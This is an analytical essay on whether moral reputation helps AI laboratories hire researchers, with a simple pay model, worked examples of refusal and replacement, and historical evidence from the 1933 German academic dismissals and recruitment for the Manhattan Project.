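# Does perceived moral legitimacy give AI developers a talent advantage?

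## The claim and how to test it

Laboratories and governments compete for scientists with pay, equipment and interesting problems. People often claim that moral standing attracts scientists too. On this view, researchers prefer an employer or country whose purposes they think are right, so the side with the better purposes ends up with the better researchers. People have made this claim about the scientists who left Nazi Germany, the builders of the atomic bomb and, more recently, frontier laboratories (the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta).

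### A strong claim and a weak one

The strong form of the claim is that the side researchers see as right attracts the best minds, and that those minds decide the contest. StrategyPage's *Book Review* of David Clary's *The Lost Scientists of World War II* (2024) repeats a line usually credited to Winston Churchill's military secretary, Sir Ian Jacob, that the Allies won "because our German scientists were better than their German scientists". The reviewer grants that refugees were prominent in the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the atomic bomb, but warns that the story of their exodus is more complex than many people believe. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made a similar claim about AI in a 2025 memo to staff, while Meta was hiring away OpenAI's researchers. "Missionaries will beat mercenaries," he wrote, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Hits the Panic Button*.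 He was evidently not relying on a sense of mission alone, since he also told staff in the memo that OpenAI was reassessing pay across its research organisation.

The weak form of the claim is that a good reputation lowers the cost of hiring some people. *AI companies are competing for talent with more than pay packages* (Lazzaro, 2024) made roughly this claim after the safety researcher Jan Leike left OpenAI for Anthropic, suggesting that a company's safety record might be starting to matter, alongside access to computing power and reported pay packages of up to $10 million. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, goes a little further. *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why they turned them down* (Fore, 2026) quotes him as writing that of the thousands of people Anthropic has recruited, "many joined because we were known for some responsible or positive practice".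 Amodei asks these recruits to give that reason to the companies they turned down, hoping the companies will adopt the practice too. If they do, Anthropic's hiring advantage should shrink as the moral gap between the employers narrows.

Amodei's account is useful, but he is a recruiter with an interest in the answer, and he hears mostly from people who accepted. Those people have some reason to mention principle to their new employer before they mention money. Fore also reports that when Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026, the average employee's stake was worth more than $40 million. Amodei seems to have seen the problem himself. According to 新智元's *Anthropic CEO急了* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology press, he had already warned staff that more and more people were joining for the money and not for the mission.

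The weak claim does not imply the strong one. A laboratory might save a lot on salaries because some people admire it, and still lose to a rival with more computers. The strong claim also requires that the admirers be numerous or unusually able, that the rival be unable to find substitutes for them, and that the resulting difference in talent outweigh all the other factors that decide a technical race.

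### Whose judgement counts

Perceived moral legitimacy is a researcher's own judgement that an employer or state, and the way it will use the work, are morally acceptable. Public reputation is separate but influences that judgement. *Microlevel Judgments of Organizational Legitimacy* (Thaler, Sievert and colleagues, 2026) calls the individual's judgement "propriety" and collective approval "validity". Its two survey experiments, with 1,866 people in Germany, described organisations carrying out public tasks, such as running a vaccination centre, and varied the signs of approval that respondents saw. Approval from peers shifted people's own judgements, while approval from authorities mattered less than expected. The strongest influence was whether the organisation seemed to be the right kind of body for the task. The study supports the distinction, but its respondents weren't choosing jobs,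 so it doesn't show how much either kind of judgement matters in hiring.

Experts who know the same facts can disagree about whether an employer is legitimate. Leike resigned from OpenAI in 2024, saying that the company had put products ahead of safety. Two years later, minutes after winning the most prestigious award in mathematics, Jacob Tsimerman announced that he was joining OpenAI's safety division (Tiku, 2026, *Why tech companies are poaching top economists*). A test of the claim should therefore measure how many researchers consider an employer legitimate, and which ones, rather than label the employer legitimate or not.

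A low opinion of an industry does not always keep people out of it. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), Joe Carlsmith explains why he moved from a grant-making organisation to a frontier laboratory. He thinks no developer, including Anthropic, has an adequate plan for keeping the risk of building superintelligence to a level that a prudent civilisation would accept. He took the job anyway, to help design the character of Anthropic's model, Claude. He also decided to accept company shares for now, and says he gave weight to his own security and his family as well as to altruistic aims. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei similarly recalls asking himself whether to work on AI at all, and concluding that the dangers depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it.

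Conscience can therefore lead people either to avoid a harmful employer, so that they take no part in the harm, or to apply there to reduce it. *Sorting and wage premiums in immoral work* (Schneider, Brun and Weber, 2024) gives the example of a worker who joins a tobacco company to design safer products. If most conscientious people reasoned like that worker, a bad reputation might even attract some of them. But in their job experiments, Schneider and colleagues found that the wish to stay uninvolved was the stronger motive.

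A developer has a talent advantage if it can hire or keep better researchers than an otherwise equally attractive rival, or the same researchers for less pay. The main difficulty in testing for this advantage is that real rivals are almost never otherwise equal.

### A model of the choice

Suppose a researcher has offers from employers A and B. She values each offer as follows:

value of an offer = pay + other attractions + (weight on ethics × moral rating of the employer)

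The other attractions, such as colleagues, equipment and location, are measured in money. She gives the moral rating herself, and it can be negative. The weight is the amount of pay she would give up for one more point of moral rating, and for some people it is close to zero.

She chooses B if B's total is higher. Rearranging the terms gives the smallest pay gap that will bring her to B:

extra pay needed at B = (A's other attractions − B's other attractions) + weight × (A's rating − B's rating)

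A researcher's compensating pay difference is the extra pay she needs to accept a job she finds worse in some other respect. Suppose she rates developer A at +3 and developer B at −2 for moral legitimacy, and her weight is $40,000 a year for each point. If the jobs are otherwise alike, B has to offer her $200,000 a year more than A. A colleague with the same moral opinions but a weight of $2,000 needs only $10,000 more. A third researcher, who rates B above A, needs extra pay to join A. If B also has computers that the first researcher values at $150,000 a year, she needs only $50,000 more to join B, although her moral opinion of it hasn't changed.

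In 1776, Adam Smith argued that opera singers and dancers earned so much partly because the public looked down on their trade. He predicted that their pay would fall if the prejudice faded, since more people would apply. Schneider and colleagues model this idea in a form close to the one above. In their model, a worker subtracts from the wage an amount for effort and an amount for immorality, which is the worker's concern for morality multiplied by the job's perceived immorality. The worker accepts the job if the result is at least as good as the alternative. They predict that immoral work will pay more if workers care enough about morality, and that the people who take it will be those who care least. Their model gives each job the same immorality score for every worker, but AI researchers disagree about how moral each employer is, so individual ratings seem more accurate for them.

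*Equalizing wage differentials* (Williams, 2015) sets out the standard account of how much more B will have to pay, which comes from the economist Sherwin Rosen. In his model, there are "clean" jobs and "dirty" jobs, and workers are equally productive but differ in how much they mind dirt. Employers fill the dirty jobs with the workers who mind least, and the pay gap settles at the extra pay needed to attract the last person they need, the marginal worker. The others in dirty jobs would have accepted a smaller gap, so they gain the difference. Workers who mind more than the marginal worker stay in clean jobs, and the pay gap is the same whether they are mildly reluctant or would refuse a dirty job at any wage.

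Charles and Guryan (2008), in *Prejudice and Wages*, found a pattern of this kind when they tested a theory of employer prejudice on American data. Black workers' relative wages were lower in states where the marginal white person was more prejudiced, but the views of the most prejudiced people in a state had no effect. If the same holds for AI talent, the researchers with the strongest objections, who write the open letters and resign in public, may have no influence on what the employer pays.

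Pay gaps alone are also poor evidence. American doctors earned about 32 percent more than dentists, and Williams recounts that Milton Friedman and Simon Kuznets attributed most of the gap to barriers that kept people out of medicine, not to anything disagreeable about the work. Differences in ability can also mislead. Able people can earn more anywhere, and they may accept less than they could earn in exchange for a pleasanter job, so a comparison of average salaries can hide a real compensating difference. If they also accept lower pay for a clear conscience, the researchers who refuse a distrusted employer will tend to be better than average. But that employer can also make its largest offers to the ablest people, who would then give up more money by refusing. We can't tell from theory alone which effect is larger.

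### Refusal and replacement

Researchers' moral preferences can affect where they work without giving either employer a talent advantage. Suppose 100 researchers are choosing between two employers, A and B, each with 50 places to fill. Thirty refuse to work for B, and the other 70 have no preference. B fills its 50 places from the 70, and A hires the 30 refusers and the remaining 20. Both employers are fully staffed, and B pays no extra because even the last person it hires does not mind working there.

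If all the researchers are equally good, refusal doesn't change how much research either employer produces, because someone else able to do the job fills each refuser's place. This is called replacement. If each refuser instead produces 2 units of research and everyone else produces 1, A's 30 refusers and 20 others produce 80 units, while B's 50 others produce 50. Had the researchers been split at random, each employer would have had, on average, 15 refusers and 35 others, who would have produced 65 units. Refusal therefore shifts 15 units from B to A, almost a quarter of what B would have produced.

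The result changes quickly with the assumptions:

| Researchers who refuse B | Worth of each refuser | A's total | B's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 | 50 | 50 |
| 30 | 1.1 | 53 | 50 |
| 30 | 2 | 80 | 50 |
| 30 | 0.5 | 35 | 50 |
| 60 | 1 | 50 | 40 |

So refusal hurts B only if too few people are willing to join it or the refusers are unusually good. If the refusers are worse than average, A's good reputation hurts A instead. In the last row, only 40 people are willing to join B, so ten of its places stay empty and ten refusers find no place at A.

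B can try to fill the shortage by offering higher pay. Suppose the ten least reluctant refusers would each join for an extra $50,000 a year or less. If B can negotiate with each recruit separately, it needs at most $500,000 a year. If it has to give all 50 of its staff the same raise, it needs up to $2.5 million. Either way, the moral objection raises B's costs, which is the weak claim. Whether it also defeats B depends on how much money B has.

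The arithmetic assumes that people who refuse B go to A, but they might stay in a university or leave the field, and then A gains nothing. It also counts researchers as if each worked alone. If progress depends on a handful of exceptional people, losing two or three of them could matter more than keeping the other 97. If it depends on large, well-equipped teams, even a distinguished researcher who refuses may be easy to do without.

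### Rival explanations

Good researchers may gather on the side that many people regard as right for reasons other than its perceived moral legitimacy. The most obvious is expulsion, a departure forced by dismissal or persecution. Scientists who lost their posts in the German dismissals of 1933 could not choose to keep their old jobs, so their leaving is weak evidence of what they would have chosen.

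Pay and equity are a rival explanation wherever the admired employer is also getting rich. The effect of colleagues is harder to separate out. A few eminent people may move on principle and others may follow to work with them, so that fifty people appear to have made a moral judgement that only five made. Equipment and computing power matter because some research is impossible without them. Technical momentum, the attraction of the group that seems to be ahead, can also reverse cause and effect, since success attracts talent and often improves a group's reputation.

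Patriotism is hard to separate from perceived moral legitimacy because it is partly a moral view. A scientist who joins a weapons programme because she thinks her country's cause is just is acting on perceived moral legitimacy, but an observer could not easily distinguish her from a colleague who would serve the country whatever it did.

Four questions help to tell these explanations apart in any particular case:

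- Did people choose to leave or stay away, or did someone force them out? Only a choice shows what weight they gave to ethics.
- What else changed at the same time? If pay, colleagues, computing power or the threat of war shifted along with the employer's reputation, the movement of people cannot all count as evidence for legitimacy.
- Who replaced the people who refused, how quickly, and were the replacements as good?
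- Did the work suffer? B in the example filled every place and still lost 15 units, so a full payroll does not prove that refusal was harmless. Equally, a famous resignation does not prove damage. The useful comparison is with what the employer would probably have produced had the refusers joined, and that usually has to be estimated from delays, failed projects or the progress of a similar programme elsewhere.

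## The dismissals of 1933 and where the scientists went

In April 1933, just over two months after Adolf Hitler became chancellor, the German government began removing Jewish scientists and political opponents from the universities. Many of them went on to work in Britain and the United States, and some helped build the atomic bomb. Most of those who left had already lost their posts because of their ancestry, so their departure is better evidence of how losing scientists harms a country than of what scientists do when they have a choice.

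### The law and its exemptions

German professors were civil servants, so the government could remove them by changing the rules of the civil service, which it did on 7 April 1933. Section 3 of the *Law for the Restoration of the Professional Civil Service (April 7, 1933)*, translated in German History in Documents and Images, ordered the retirement of officials "of non-Aryan descent". Section 4 allowed the government to dismiss officials whose political past cast doubt on their loyalty. People removed under either section got no pension if they had served less than ten years. Four days later, the *First Ordinance to Implement the Law* defined "non-Aryan" to include anyone with even one Jewish parent or grandparent, so baptised Christians of Jewish descent also lost their posts.

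The law had three exemptions, which President Paul von Hindenburg had insisted on, according to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Law for the Restoration of the Professional Civil Service*. They covered civil servants who had been in post since August 1914, men who had fought at the front in the First World War, and people who had lost a father or son in it. Few Jewish professors had held their posts since 1914, so most of those who kept their jobs qualified as front-line veterans. Officials applied the front-line test strictly, and excluded military doctors who had worked in field hospitals because they had not come under enemy fire.

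The reprieve ended with a regulation of 14 November 1935, reprinted in German History in Documents and Images' *The Reich Citizenship Law of September 15, 1935*, which retired the remaining Jewish civil servants at the end of that year. After Germany annexed Austria in 1938, the universities there went through the same process much faster. The University of Vienna's *Expulsion of teachers and students in 1938* counts around 350 teachers driven out, more than 200 on "racial" grounds and 130 on "political" ones. By 1939 about a fifth of all academics in Germany had lost their positions.

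### What Germany lost

The economist Fabian Waldinger measured the damage to German research in *Bombs, brains, and science* (2016). He compared the share of scientists the government dismissed with the share of citations those scientists had earned for papers published before 1933.

| Field | Share of scientists dismissed | Their share of citations to pre-1933 papers |
|---|---|---|
| Physics | 15.0% | 64% |
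| Chemistry | 14.1% | 23.4% |
| Mathematics | 18.7% | 61.3% |

Counts of the chemists affected vary with the group covered. *German Jewish Émigrés and U.S. Invention* (Moser, Voena and Waldinger, 2013) reports that 93 of 535 chemists in Germany and Austria, or 17.4 percent, were dismissed by 1941. According to the Minnesota Daily, the historian Ute Deichmann found that 25 percent of chemists emigrated or lost their posts.

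The dismissed physicists and mathematicians were much better than average and included a large part of the country's best. The government selected them by ancestry, so their quality isn't evidence that better scientists are more particular about whom they work for.

Waldinger then compared the loss of scientists with the loss of buildings. The dismissals and Allied bombing each hit some science departments and spared others, for reasons unrelated to how well their research was going, so later differences between departments probably came from the losses themselves. Losing 10 percent of its scientists lowered a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations in the short run, while losing 10 percent of its facilities lowered it by only 0.05 (a standard deviation measures how much output typically varies). The bombed departments recovered, but those that had lost scientists were still behind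 in 1980.

The dismissals did lasting harm because departments recruited weaker scientists from then on. The scientists who kept their posts did not become less productive when they lost their colleagues. Losing stars did the most damage, because stars attract other successful scientists. Students suffered as well. In *Quality matters*, Waldinger (2010) found that in mathematics, each standard deviation of faculty quality raised a doctoral student's chance of becoming a full professor by 10 percentage points.

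Waldinger compared German departments that lost many scientists with departments that lost few. All of them were under the same regime and shared its reputation, so his result can't be due to good people avoiding Germany because of its terrible name. The damaged departments differed from the others in their lack of good colleagues.

After 1933, Germany replaced many of the scientists it had expelled, but the replacements were not as good, and the shortfall outlasted the regime by decades. This evidence comes from a time when a physicist could do important work with modest equipment. Where research depends on very expensive machines, people may matter less relative to capital than they did in the departments Waldinger studied.

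### What the United States gained

Moser and colleagues used chemical patents to measure the benefit to America because the émigré physicists' war work was often secret and rarely patented. Of the 93 dismissed chemists, 26 became professionally active in the United States. The economists looked at 166 US Patent Office technology classes in which academic chemists from Germany or Austria held patents. Émigrés to the United States held patents in 60 of these classes, and only other German and Austrian chemists did in the remaining 106. The economists then counted patents by American inventors, excluding the émigrés' own.

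After 1933, American inventors took out at least 75.4 more patents a year in each émigré class than expected from the trend in the other classes. This was an increase of about 31 percent relative to the other classes' average of 240.9 patents a year.

This estimate is too high if the émigrés moved into fields that were about to boom anyway, and too low if American employers kept them out of the most promising fields. To correct for this, the economists used an instrument, which is something that affects the suspected cause and affects the outcome only through that cause. Their instrument was the set of fields in which dismissed chemists had patented before 1933, whether or not those chemists ever reached America. Chemists in Berlin in the 1920s are very unlikely to have chosen their research topics by predicting which American fields would flourish in the 1950s.

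A field in which a dismissed chemist had patented before 1933 was about 34 percentage points more likely than other fields to become an émigré field. After 1933, American inventors produced 57.8 extra patents a year in the dismissed chemists' fields. If the émigrés caused all of that increase, their effect in a field they entered was 57.8 divided by 0.34, or about 170 patents a year, an increase of 71 percent.

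The larger figure suggests that émigrés ended up in weaker fields than scientists of their ability deserved. It may be somewhat too high, because the estimates fall and become less certain when the economists account for each field's earlier trend. Most of the gain came from inventors who were new to the émigrés' fields, while established inventors did not become more productive. In both America and Germany, then, good scientists had their largest effect through the people they attracted.

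This evidence shows how valuable the scientists were, but not why they came. The instrument works only because a German law triggered their departure. If the chemists had left by choice, those who left might have differed from the rest in ways that also affected American patenting, and the estimate would be much harder to trust.

### Getting out

*Persecution and Escape* (Becker, Lindenthal and colleagues, 2024) traced 1,327 academics of Jewish origin who lost their posts in Germany. By January 1939, 74 percent of them had emigrated, compared with 31 percent of the Jewish population as a whole. Six percent of the academics died as a direct or indirect result of Nazi persecution.

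Contacts made a great difference. The mathematician Richard Courant, whom the government had placed on leave from Göttingen, reached Cambridge in 1933 and New York University a year later. He received dozens of letters asking for help. He found his younger colleague Fritz John a temporary place at Cambridge, then a permanent one in Kentucky, and eventually brought him to New York.

To find out how much such ties mattered in general, Becker and colleagues counted how many of each academic's former colleagues had emigrated by January 1935. A simple comparison might mislead, because an academic with many well-connected colleagues was probably well connected in other ways. The economists therefore used the number of colleagues dismissed early as an instrument for the number who emigrated early. Early dismissal pushed people to emigrate early, and the exemptions in the 1933 law meant that similar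 academics could lose their posts at different times. For example, a Jewish academic who had come under fire in the war might keep his post until 1935, while another of the same age who had served behind the lines lost his in 1933. Among academics who had worked in the same place and subject, the number of colleagues dismissed in the first wave was therefore close to random.

Ten additional ties to early émigrés made an academic 5 percentage points more likely to leave by 1939. That is a large increase in ties, since the average academic had about eleven, but the effect was about as large as that of having worked abroad before 1933. The effect was 3.5 points in the natural sciences and medicine and 14.8 in the humanities and social sciences. Foreign departments could judge a German chemist from published papers, but they often needed a colleague's recommendation to judge a historian.

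Scholars abroad also organised help. In Britain, William Beveridge, the director of the London School of Economics, set up the Academic Assistance Council in May 1933, and the physicist Ernest Rutherford became its president. In New York, the Emergency Committee in Aid of Displaced German Scholars paid universities part of the salary of each refugee they hired, and the Rockefeller Foundation often paid another part. The New York committee had money for only about 335 of some 6,000 applicants. It preferred established scholars, partly to avoid setting refugees against young Americans looking for work in the Depression. The refugees' own organisation, founded in Zurich by the pathologist Philipp Schwartz, published a list of displaced scholars with their ages, specialities and languages for departments that might hire them.

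### What decided the destination

Becker and colleagues found that where émigrés went depended heavily on where their former colleagues had settled, which would not have mattered much if they had chosen mainly on moral grounds. Ten more ties to early émigrés in Britain or the United States raised the chance of moving to one of those two countries by 43 percentage points, while ten more ties to early émigrés elsewhere lowered it by 36 points. These numbers are less secure than the 5-point estimate because the economists could not use their instrument here. Early dismissal predicts that people will emigrate but not where they will go. Still, the pattern is consistent with people going where someone could find them a job.

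A scholar's chance of getting a visa also often depended on having a job. American law exempted professors from the immigration quotas if they had taught for the previous two years and were coming to teach. Scholars who had been out of work too long could lose this exemption, and then had to collect affidavits from relatives in America and persuade an unfriendly consul. After the war began, the United States also demanded guarantees of large cash deposits, and barely 10 percent of the Jews on the waiting lists could qualify.

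Some American employers shared the prejudice that the refugees were fleeing. Moser and colleagues recount that the chemical company Du Pont turned down Carl Neuberg, a founder of modern biochemistry, because he "looked" too Jewish. Universities accepted biochemists and physical chemists but not organic chemists, and were more willing to take émigrés in fields where American research was weak. The United States was a second choice for many chemists. Arnold Weissberger went to Rochester, where he worked for Kodak, only after he had failed to get a university post in Britain. Gertrud Kornfeld tried England first, then moved to Vienna on a fellowship, and then to America.

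In January 1945, 473 of the academics whom Becker and colleagues traced were in the United States and 246 in Britain. Another 67 were in what is now Israel, 46 in Switzerland and 36 in Turkey. Istanbul was among the most important stops on the way, employing 51 of these academics at some point between 1934 and 1945, more than Oxford (44) and almost as many as Cambridge (57). Turkey was a one-party state at the time, but its government was rebuilding the university in 1933 and had vacancies to fill. After talks with Schwartz, it quickly hired dozens of professors.

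A few went to the Soviet Union. The mathematician Fritz Noether took a post in Tomsk. The Soviet police arrested him in 1937, and the state executed him in 1941. The physicist Fritz Houtermans, a communist, moved from England to Kharkiv in 1935 and is one of the clearer cases of an émigré who chose a country for its politics. The police arrested him in 1937, and in 1940 the Soviet Union handed him over to the Gestapo. His case shows that a state can attract scientists who see it as legitimate even when it doesn't deserve that view.

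### Those who had a choice

Only scientists whom the law did not target can show how German scientists weighed conscience against career. This excludes several well-known émigrés who were not of Jewish origin. The authorities persecuted the mathematicians Emil Artin and Kurt Friedrichs because their wives were Jewish. The 130 teachers expelled from Vienna on political grounds may have had strong principles, but they did not choose to leave either.

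James Franck, a Nobel laureate in physics at Göttingen, is a borderline case. He was Jewish but exempt from the law, and he resigned in protest on 17 April 1933, ten days after it came in. He could have kept his post for a while, but Becker and colleagues point out that the rules of 1935 would have removed almost everyone who resigned in this way.

Erwin Schrödinger, an Austrian Catholic who held Max Planck's former chair in Berlin, had not been dismissed, but he left in the summer of 1933 out of disgust with the regime. The Oxford physicist Frederick Lindemann, who was touring Germany to recruit refugees with money from the company ICI, found him a fellowship at Oxford. In 1936 Schrödinger took a chair at Graz in Austria. After Germany annexed Austria, he published a letter declaring his support for Hitler, which he later regretted. The new authorities dismissed him anyway, and he escaped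 and settled in Dublin.

Unlike most people in this section, the pharmacologist Otto Krayer risked his career by refusing to replace a dismissed scientist. In 1933 the government offered him the chair in Düsseldorf from which it had removed Philipp Ellinger, who was Jewish. Krayer, then in his early thirties, wrote to the ministry that he considered the dismissals an injustice and could not accept. The ministry barred him from academic posts and state libraries. He went to London on a Rockefeller fellowship, then to Beirut, and finally to Harvard.

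Max Delbrück, a young physicist in Berlin who was turning to biology, left for California in 1937. He disliked the regime, but that motive is harder to separate from career and pay. Nazi officials had judged him politically unfit to become a university lecturer, so he had poor prospects at home, and the Rockefeller Foundation was offering to pay for the work he wanted to do.

Unlike these few, most of the leading scientists who were free to stay did so. Planck remained president of the Kaiser Wilhelm Society, which ran Germany's main research institutes. In May 1933 he met Hitler and argued, without success, that driving out Jewish scientists would harm the country. The chemist Otto Hahn proposed that a group of professors protest together. As Hahn remembered it, Planck replied that if thirty professors protested, 150 others would come forward the next day to support Hitler, because they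 wanted the thirty jobs. Whether or not Planck's numbers were right, he was the most senior physicist in Germany, and he expected scientists who protested to be easy to replace and advised his colleagues accordingly.

Werner Heisenberg considered resigning in 1933. Planck persuaded him that he would do more good by staying and protecting what he could of German science until the regime fell. Heisenberg turned down American offers later in the decade, even after an SS newspaper attacked him in 1937 for teaching Einstein's physics. Hahn kept his institute, and in 1938 he helped his colleague Lise Meitner escape across the Dutch border. Max von Laue opposed the regime more openly than any of them. He compared Einstein's treatment with Galileo's in a 1933 speech to German physicists, and fought to keep the Nazi physicist Johannes Stark out of the Prussian Academy. He later said he stayed partly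 because he didn't want to take a foreign post from someone who needed it more.

Scientists who stayed in Germany did not necessarily approve of the regime. Von Laue had about as low an opinion of it as anyone could, yet he worked in Germany throughout the war. Some scientists stayed out of patriotism or loyalty to students, some out of ambition, and some because they agreed with the government. Several who stayed later worked on the German uranium project.

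### How much of this was reputation?

The exodus gives little support to the claim that moral standing attracts talent. The scientists who made the largest difference abroad left because Germany forced them out, not because they had compared it with its rivals and judged it worse. Where they went depended mostly on their contacts, the aid committees and the available jobs. Britain and the United States gained by admitting some of them and would have gained more by admitting others. Sir Ian Jacob's remark that the Allies had the better German scientists is fair, but the Allies had many of them because the German civil service law had removed them from their posts.

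Freedom and safety surely mattered to the émigrés. Most would not have returned to their old posts under Hitler even if he had offered them, and many of those with two offers preferred a democracy. But very few had two offers, and the countries with the freest politics also had some of the best universities. Becker and colleagues attribute the pull of Britain and America to their leading universities and lower barriers of language and culture.

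The scientists who could have stayed are the better test, and only a handful left. That doesn't show that the rest didn't care. A German professor who resigned in 1933 gave up a salary, a pension and often an institute, in the middle of a depression. In return he got the chance to compete for a temporary grant, in a foreign language, against colleagues who had nowhere else to go. In the pay calculation set out earlier, the other advantages of staying were so large that only someone who put enormous weight on ethics would have left. A researcher who moves between two American companies gives up far less, so a much weaker preference could show up in the figures.

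Waldinger's work on star scientists suggests that even a few departures on principle could have done lasting damage, because losing a leading scientist may make it harder to hire good people for decades. If Planck, Heisenberg and von Laue had followed Schrödinger out of Germany in 1933, the harm to German physics might have been disproportionate to their number. They stayed, so we can't tell from the German case how large it would have been.

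## Recruitment for the Manhattan Project, and the people who refused

Most of the scientists who designed the atomic bomb at Los Alamos, a secret laboratory in New Mexico, could have kept the jobs they already had, so their decisions are better evidence of moral motives than the departures from Germany in 1933. Many believed in the cause, especially while they thought Germany might build a bomb first. But that belief doesn't explain why they chose the bomb over other war work, and almost none of them left when Germany surrendered.

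### Frisch and Peierls

The British work on the bomb began with two refugees whom the authorities had kept off more urgent projects. In early 1940, physicists at the University of Birmingham were developing secret radar equipment. Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls could not join the radar work, because Frisch, an Austrian, counted as an enemy alien and the Berlin-born Peierls did not become a British subject until that spring. They turned to nuclear fission, the splitting of uranium atoms, which few people in Britain expected to matter in the war. Frisch and his aunt, Lise Meitner, had published the first explanation of fission a year earlier.

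Physicists who had considered a uranium bomb generally assumed it would need tons of ordinary uranium. Frisch and Peierls calculated that about a kilogram of the rare form, uranium-235, would be enough if someone could separate it out. The true amount is many times larger, but an aircraft could still carry it. They set out the idea in a memorandum in March 1940, and the government formed a committee to study it. The committee at first kept the two men out of its meetings because of their origins. Its report in 1941 helped convince American officials that a bomb was practical.

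Frisch and Peierls also warned that the bomb would probably kill large numbers of civilians, which might make it unsuitable for Britain to use. They recommended building it anyway, because Germany might be doing the same and they saw no protection except the ability to retaliate. Many later recruits justified their work in this way. But Frisch and Peierls had not chosen fission over radar on moral grounds. They had come to Britain because of German persecution, and they worked on fission because British suspicion kept them out of radar research.

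### How Oppenheimer staffed Los Alamos

General Leslie Groves took charge of the American project in the autumn of 1942. He chose J. Robert Oppenheimer, a theoretical physicist at Berkeley, to direct the laboratory that would design the bomb. The first plan called for more than 100 trained scientists, but Oppenheimer (1954), in *Oppenheimer Replies*, recalled that almost every competent scientist was already doing military work. Many nuclear physicists were at the Radiation Laboratory of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which despite its name developed radar. Others were studying plutonium in Chicago or separating uranium at Berkeley. Oppenheimer therefore mostly had to persuade people to leave one war job for another.

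Oppenheimer first recruited people he knew. Several university groups had been making measurements and calculations for him, and they formed the core of the new staff. According to Seidel's *"Military laboratory" evolves into academic outpost*, he told his superiors that a small, isolated laboratory needed warmth and trust, and that he could be sure of these only with men he had known before. He also recruited David Hawkins, a philosopher and a friend from Berkeley, who joined after Oppenheimer telephoned him unexpectedly in May 1943, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Manhattan Project Spotlight*.

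At Princeton, Oppenheimer recruited a whole team at once. Robert Wilson, then in his twenties, led about twenty people working on a method of separating uranium that had just lost its funding to a rival method. Wilson described them as having "lots of spirit and technique, but nothing to do". Seidel writes that the physicist in charge of the Princeton project complained that Oppenheimer had taken his best people without asking. From then on, James Conant, the president of Harvard and a senior official in wartime research, approached the department heads and laboratory directors who were likely to object before Oppenheimer spoke to the scientist. If the scientist hesitated, Conant or Groves wrote to tell him how important his sacrifice would be for the war.

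This system nearly failed at the start. In January 1943 Oppenheimer told Conant that of the men he had approached, only Robert Bacher, a Cornell physicist working on radar at MIT, had agreed to come. Groves wanted a military laboratory with the scientists in uniform. Bacher, Isidor Rabi and two others were horrified to learn this when they met Oppenheimer in a New York hotel on 30 January. They feared that officers could overrule them on any question and that the laboratory would lose its scientific independence. Groves agreed to keep it civilian until at least January 1944. Bacher joined, but handed in a resignation that would take effect the day the army took over. The army never did take over. Physicists came closest to refusing Los Alamos as a group in this dispute over who would run it, and they seem not to have raised the ethics of the bomb.

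With that settled, Oppenheimer toured the country. He had to tell scientists enough to convince them that the work could succeed in time to affect the war. Some recruits learned more than the rules allowed. In *Feynman on Los Alamos*, Feynman remembers Wilson walking into his office at Princeton and saying he was going to reveal a secret. Recruits had to sign up more or less for the duration of the war and live behind a fence, with strict limits on travel. The army later censored their letters.

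The laboratory offered the scientists almost no extra money for the isolation and the secrecy, so their compensating pay difference was roughly zero. It set some salaries by a scientist's degree and the years since he received it, a scale that other wartime research projects also used. It set others by a rule of "no loss, no gain", so a professor who had earned $3,000 for a ten-month academic year received $3,600 for a full year, the same $300 a month. The laboratory had no approved system of raises until February 1944, and it practically froze salaries above $400 a month. Some technicians earned more than the younger scientists because the laboratory had to pay them the market rate.

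Young men had another material reason to join. Most of the scientific and technical staff were under thirty and liable for military service, and the laboratory tried hard to have their call-up deferred. Few can have ignored that advantage, whatever they thought of the bomb. After the War Department stopped deferring men under 22 in February 1944, the laboratory arranged for its drafted young scientists to return as soldiers in the Special Engineer Detachment. The army also posted newly trained technical graduates to the laboratory. These soldiers went where the army sent them, so their presence is not evidence of what attracted them.

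Oppenheimer later wrote that most of the people he spoke to came. Seidel gives a lower figure, 15 of the 33 physicists Oppenheimer set out to recruit. Oppenheimer may also have been counting junior staff, who were easier to move. Several of the other 18 were unavailable for practical reasons. One worked at Berkeley for Ernest Lawrence, who would not release him, and John van Vleck could not be recruited from Harvard, even though Conant was its president. Two who came to Los Alamos left soon afterwards. Felix Bloch went to work on radar, and Edward Condon, Oppenheimer's deputy, resigned because Groves wanted to stop scientists in different parts of the project from sharing information.

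### Why they came

Oppenheimer gave the best-known explanation of why scientists joined. He wrote that almost everyone realised that the bomb might decide the war, that the work was a unique chance to use science for the country, and that success would make history. Excitement, devotion and patriotism, he said, eventually outweighed their doubts about disappearing into the desert. He wrote this in March 1954, while defending himself against the charge that he was a security risk, so he had good reason to stress patriotism. But he listed excitement first, and said of his own decision to take on the work in 1942 that he felt "challenged by the problem".

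Fear of Germany appears in nearly every account. The physicist Eugene Wigner, a refugee from Hungary who taught at Princeton, concluded from the discovery of fission in Berlin that Germany would probably build the first bomb. In July 1939 he and Leo Szilard, another Hungarian, asked Albert Einstein to raise the alarm, as Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Princeton, Einstein, and the Bomb* describes. The chemist Glenn Seaborg, who worked on plutonium in Chicago, told the Academy of Achievement that young people who regret the bomb did not live through the period "when we thought we were losing the race with Adolf Hitler". Germany had a uranium project, but it never came close to producing a weapon.

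This fear changed some scientists' moral judgement of the work. Wilson had been a pacifist before the war, and Einstein had been one for most of his life. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist working in Liverpool, agonised over the bomb and decided that the Allies needed one so that Germany would not dare to use its own. These men thought making an atomic bomb was acceptable, though not good, because the alternative was for Hitler alone to have one, so the work's moral legitimacy in their eyes depended on who the enemy was.

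Scientists' willingness to work on the bomb also depended on what they believed the government would do with it. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical work at Los Alamos, told an interviewer for IEER's *Always the Target* that he and his colleagues thought Germany was the first target until it surrendered. He was amazed to learn decades later that officials had discussed using the bomb on a Japanese fleet as early as May 1943. Secrecy kept these scientists from learning about the plans, so Groves did not have to change the weapon's intended use to make it acceptable to them.

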